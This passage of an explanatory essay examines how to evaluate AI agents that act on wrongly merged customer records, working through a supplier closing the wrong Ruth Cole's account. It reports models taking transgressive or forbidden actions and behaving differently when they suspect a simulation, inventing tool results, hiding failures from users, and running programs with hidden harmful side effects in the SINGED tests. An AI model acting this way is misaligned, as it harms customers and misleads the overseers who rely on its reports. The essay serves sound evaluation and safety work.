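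The operators contributed as well. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set up the task incorrectly, without an apparent solution, and that this pushed models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also assumed that models with alignment training didn't need an explicit ban on such methods. An evaluation that scored only the model would miss both faults.

In four other incidents, which Anthropic disclosed separately, the input was plainly wrong. In an evaluation partner's tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The answer to the first question is clearly yes here, but that doesn't settle the second. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's analysis found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated in those tests too.

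The replays cover only security exercises, and an edited summary may not affect a model in the same way as a fact it discovered itself. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it suspected a simulation so often. In 89% of its runs in their larger test, it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers still recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence when a model writes that its surroundings are simulated, since some models write this in real use too.

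### How much checking is enough?

Not every act deserves a check. A check is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *e* is the chance that the record is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong records the check would catch, *L* is the cost of the resulting harm and *c* is the cost of the check. If 1% of the supplier's files are wrong, a phone call to the customer would catch 80% of the errors, and a wrongful closure costs £2,000, the call is worth £16. If the call costs £5, the agent should make it. If it only wants to switch a customer to paperless bills, and a mistake costs £50 to put right, the call is worth 40p and the agent should go ahead.

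If a file lists two current addresses, the chance of a wrong record might be 50% instead of 1%, and the call would be worth £20 even for the paperless bills. An evaluator scoring the third question therefore needs to know what the agent had seen by then and how serious the act was.

Anthropic has reported progress on a related behaviour, destructive actions on live systems. In its April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the results. Anthropic was fairly confident that the worst conduct it had seen in earlier versions came from attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.

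Low test rates don't guarantee careful work, however. In June, Anthropic documented failures of the later Mythos 5 in 886 sessions of real internal use. According to the summary in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps itself but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. That description doesn't cover a merged file, which has no visible gap to prompt the model to ask.

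### Deferring an act when identity is uncertain

An agent that is unsure whose account it has can delay an action that is hard to reverse and take one that is easy to reverse instead. The supplier's agent could mark the account for closure in 14 days and write to the address on it. The letter would reach the other Ruth Cole at Park Street, and she would object.

*Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that merge records themselves. The agent may use any guess to plan its next search, but a separate program blocks a lasting change to someone's identity record until evidence that has passed its own review supports each claim the change depends on. If two records might belong to the same customer, for example, the program would require evidence that they do and would postpone the merge until any conflict was resolved. The program checks before the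 operation and again on the result, and confirms that neither the records nor the rules have changed in the meantime.

The rule is meant to prevent what Beránek calls *apparent verification*. An agent that believes the two Ruth Coles are one person may search for "Ruth Cole, Park Street", find a bill there and take it as confirmation. The bill shows only that someone of that name lives in Park Street. Under this design, the agent can still believe its guess, but it can't use that bill to justify the merge.

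Beránek hasn't built or tested the design. It could also fail if a reviewer approved bad evidence. In the supplier's case, the design would have to control the program that merged the files, because the records were already wrong when the agent closed the account. Extending the same rule to closures and payments seems sensible to me, but it would delay many legitimate requests.

A deferral rule also has to choose the right cases, which can be tested by comparing it with deferring at random. Gurram ran a simple monitor that stopped the agent after repeated tool errors or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On tasks whose answers a program could verify, the monitor stopped the agent 186 times. Without the monitor, the same model had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly, whereas 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. The monitor made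 the agent look safer mainly by making it answer less often. Part of the shortfall came from variation between runs, but the result gives no evidence that the monitor chose the right tasks to stop.

Suppose the supplier gets 10,000 closure requests a year, 100 of them on wrongly merged files. A rule that sends every file with two current addresses to a member of staff might catch 60 of the 100, but would also send 300 correct files. Reviewing all 360 would take about 30 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing 360 files chosen at random would catch about four of the wrongly merged ones.

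### Does the agent say what went wrong?

The fourth question matters even after the harm is done. If the agent reports that it found two addresses and chose one, staff can restore the heating that afternoon instead of a week later.

Laboratories test a related kind of honesty by asking models for things they can't do. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the Mythos Preview system card (the document its developer published about the model's tests), describes prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have, and others that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. When the tool was missing, Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. On missing attachments and placeholders, it did so 93.8% of the time. The earlier models had often made up both a tool call and its reply, as if a database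 had answered.

These tests cover visible gaps. A merged file has none, so an agent could do very well on the tests and still say nothing in run B, where it never noticed a problem.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) is closer to the supplier's case. It tests 11 language models on 200 tasks in which a tool is broken or the information sources don't match, and checks whether the agents conceal the failure and do something nobody requested without reporting it. The term "upward deceiver" comes from employees who hide failures from their managers.

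Faked tool results don't always show dishonesty. Across 13 mostly older models, Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. These are minimum figures, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that AI judges flagged. In 462 of the 469 runs where commercial models never used a tool, the model wrote its tool request and final answer in one message, and the surrounding program accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs under this program and in 93.5% under its native tool interface.

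An invented confirmation harms the customer equally whether the model or the surrounding program caused it. But if the program caused it, a developer who retrained the model for honesty would be fixing the wrong component. The invented answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* had a different cause, since the agents had typically accepted faulty data.

A disclosure rate should count only runs in which the agent found an error. If it found the conflicting address in 80 runs and reported it in 50, the rate is 50 of 80. Dividing by all runs would penalise the agent for not reporting errors it never saw, and failure to notice an error belongs under the third question.

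### When the output looks right

The agent sends the same message, "Your account is closed," whether it closed the right account or the wrong one. A scorer who reads only the message will pass the agent in both cases.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *SINGED*. They gave agents ordinary jobs, such as removing personal details from a document, and offered three programs for each. All three returned the same correct result, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data out, writing outside its folder or reading an unrelated file. The agents could read every program's code before running it. The programs ran in a sealed environment, and a separate log recorded which one ran and what it did.

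In the main comparison, 20 models completed 1,412 of 1,500 trials. They ran the harmful program in 167 trials, and the requested result was correct in all of them. Xu and colleagues prove that output-only scoring can't find these cases. The scorer receives the same request, input and result whether the run was harmful or harmless, so if the two kinds are equally common, it can do no better than chance.

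The agents' choices depended heavily on the order of the list. They ran the harmful program in 162 of 500 trials when it came first and in 5 of 1,000 when it came second or third. The researchers had also run a smaller study with four models, in which agents ran the harmful program in 27 of 60 trials when it came first. In all 27, the agent had opened code that showed the forbidden step. Telling agents to compare all three programs reduced the number of harmful runs from 27 to zero, but comparison made almost no difference on two new kinds of task, where agents ran the harmful program in 26 of 60 trials without it and 25 of 60 with it.

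A good score can also depend on having a safe alternative. Seven models never ran the harmful program when they could choose among three programs. When it was the only one available, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials, ranging from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3. For the supplier, this suggests that an agent that picks the right Ruth Cole from a list of two might not object when a merged file contains only the wrong one.

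SINGED concerns harmful software, not faulty records, so its rates don't carry over to the supplier, but its method does. A tester can copy the customer database before each run, compare it with the database afterwards, and list every change that the request didn't call for. That list would include an account closed in Park Street, however good the agent's message was.

### From test results to risk in use

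Suppose the supplier tests its agent on 1,000 requests with correct files, and it closes a wrong account in 0.2% of them. On requests with a wrongly merged file, it does so in 30%. Neither figure is the risk that customers face. If a share *e* of real files are wrong, the rate in use is

risk = (1 − *e*) × harm rate with correct files + *e* × harm rate with wrong files.

With 1% of files wrong, the overall rate of wrongful closures is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 30% = 0.498%, or about 0.5%. That is about 50 wrongful closures in 10,000 requests, 30 of which involve a wrong file.

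| Share of files that are wrong | Harm from correct files | Harm from wrong files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 0.19% | 1.50% | 1.69% |
| 10% | 0.18% | 3.00% | 3.18% |

The error rate is often the figure the supplier knows least about. If an audit of 200 files found two wrong merges, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The total risk is then between 0.3% and 1.3%, before allowing for uncertainty in the two harm rates. Customers whose files are harder to match face a higher risk than average, and a group in which 5% of files are wrong faces more than three times the average.

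The share of files that are wrong can also decide which model is safer. Suppose a rival model closes the wrong account in only 0.1% of requests with correct files but in 60% of those with wrong ones. If 0.1% of files are wrong, the rival is safer, closing the wrong account in 0.16% of all requests, compared with 0.23% for the first model. If 1% are wrong, the rival is less safe, at 0.70% compared with 0.50%. The two are equal when about one file in 300 is wrong.

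The 30% is an average over different cases. Suppose half of the supplier's test files contained a clue that would reveal the merge, and the agent caused harm in 10% of those and 50% of the others. If only a fifth of the merged files in real use contain such a clue, the harm rate with wrong files is 42%, and the total rises to 0.62%.

Test results from other settings can't replace these figures. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 took the harmful final step in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, though Opus 4.8 often ran out of space to continue. A difference that barely shows in a broad average can be large in one setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

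### Errors that come together

The calculation treats errors in different requests as independent, but real errors often arrive in groups, because one bad update can merge hundreds of files overnight. Suppose the supplier handles 100 closures a day, and its 1% error rate comes from one day in a hundred on which every file is wrong. The long-run average is still 0.5%, but the agent wrongly closes about one account every five days in normal periods and 30 accounts on the bad day.

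A 30-day trial has a 74% chance of missing such a day. The supplier would then measure a risk of 0.2%, consider the agent safe, and miss the chance to plan for 30 households being without heating at the same time. A limit on daily closures would help with bad days but not with scattered errors.

Repeating a check also fails to catch errors that the checks share. Suppose the agent closes an account only if two lookups agree. If each lookup were independently wrong 1% of the time, both would be wrong in at most one case in 10,000, and the total risk would fall to about 0.2%. But if both lookups read the same merged file, they always agree, and the risk stays at 0.5%.

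The effect can go the other way in tasks with many steps. An agent that needs ten records, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, will meet at least one error in 9.6% of tasks. If any one error leads to harm 30% of the time, the risk is about 3%. If the ten records all come from one table that is either right or wrong for that customer, only 1% of tasks are affected and the risk is again 0.5%. An evaluator who knows the error rate but not how errors cluster could misjudge the risk by a factor of six.

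### What the report of a test should state

Readers can apply a result to their own files only if the report gives the parts of the calculation as well as the total. The table shows invented entries for the supplier's agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumed error rate and its source | 1% of files wrongly merged, from 2 errors in an audit of 200 (plausible range 0.3% to 3.6%) |
| How errors cluster | All merges come from one identity table, so a second lookup returns the same file |
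| Result with correct files | Wrong account closed in 2 of 1,000 runs |
| Result with wrong files | Wrong account closed in 60 of 200 runs |
| Was counterevidence available? | In 100 of the 200 runs, with 10 wrong closures; in the other 100 runs there were 50 |
| Did the agent check? | It found the available counterevidence in 80 of 100 runs, and closed the wrong account in 2 of those 80 |
| Did it tell anyone? | It reported the conflict in 50 of the 80 runs |
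| Unrequested changes | Count from comparing the database before and after each run |
| Estimated risk in use | 0.5% of closures, or 0.3% to 1.3% given the uncertainty in the error rate |

These entries would lead to different decisions. In 50 of the 60 wrong closures, there was no sign of the error for the agent to find, so the supplier would gain most from repairing the identity table or adding a waiting period before closures. In eight more, the agent didn't look, and a rule requiring a check might prevent such cases. In the remaining two, the agent had seen a conflict before the closure. The supplier should read those two transcripts in full and replay them, even though they account for only a thirtieth of the harm.
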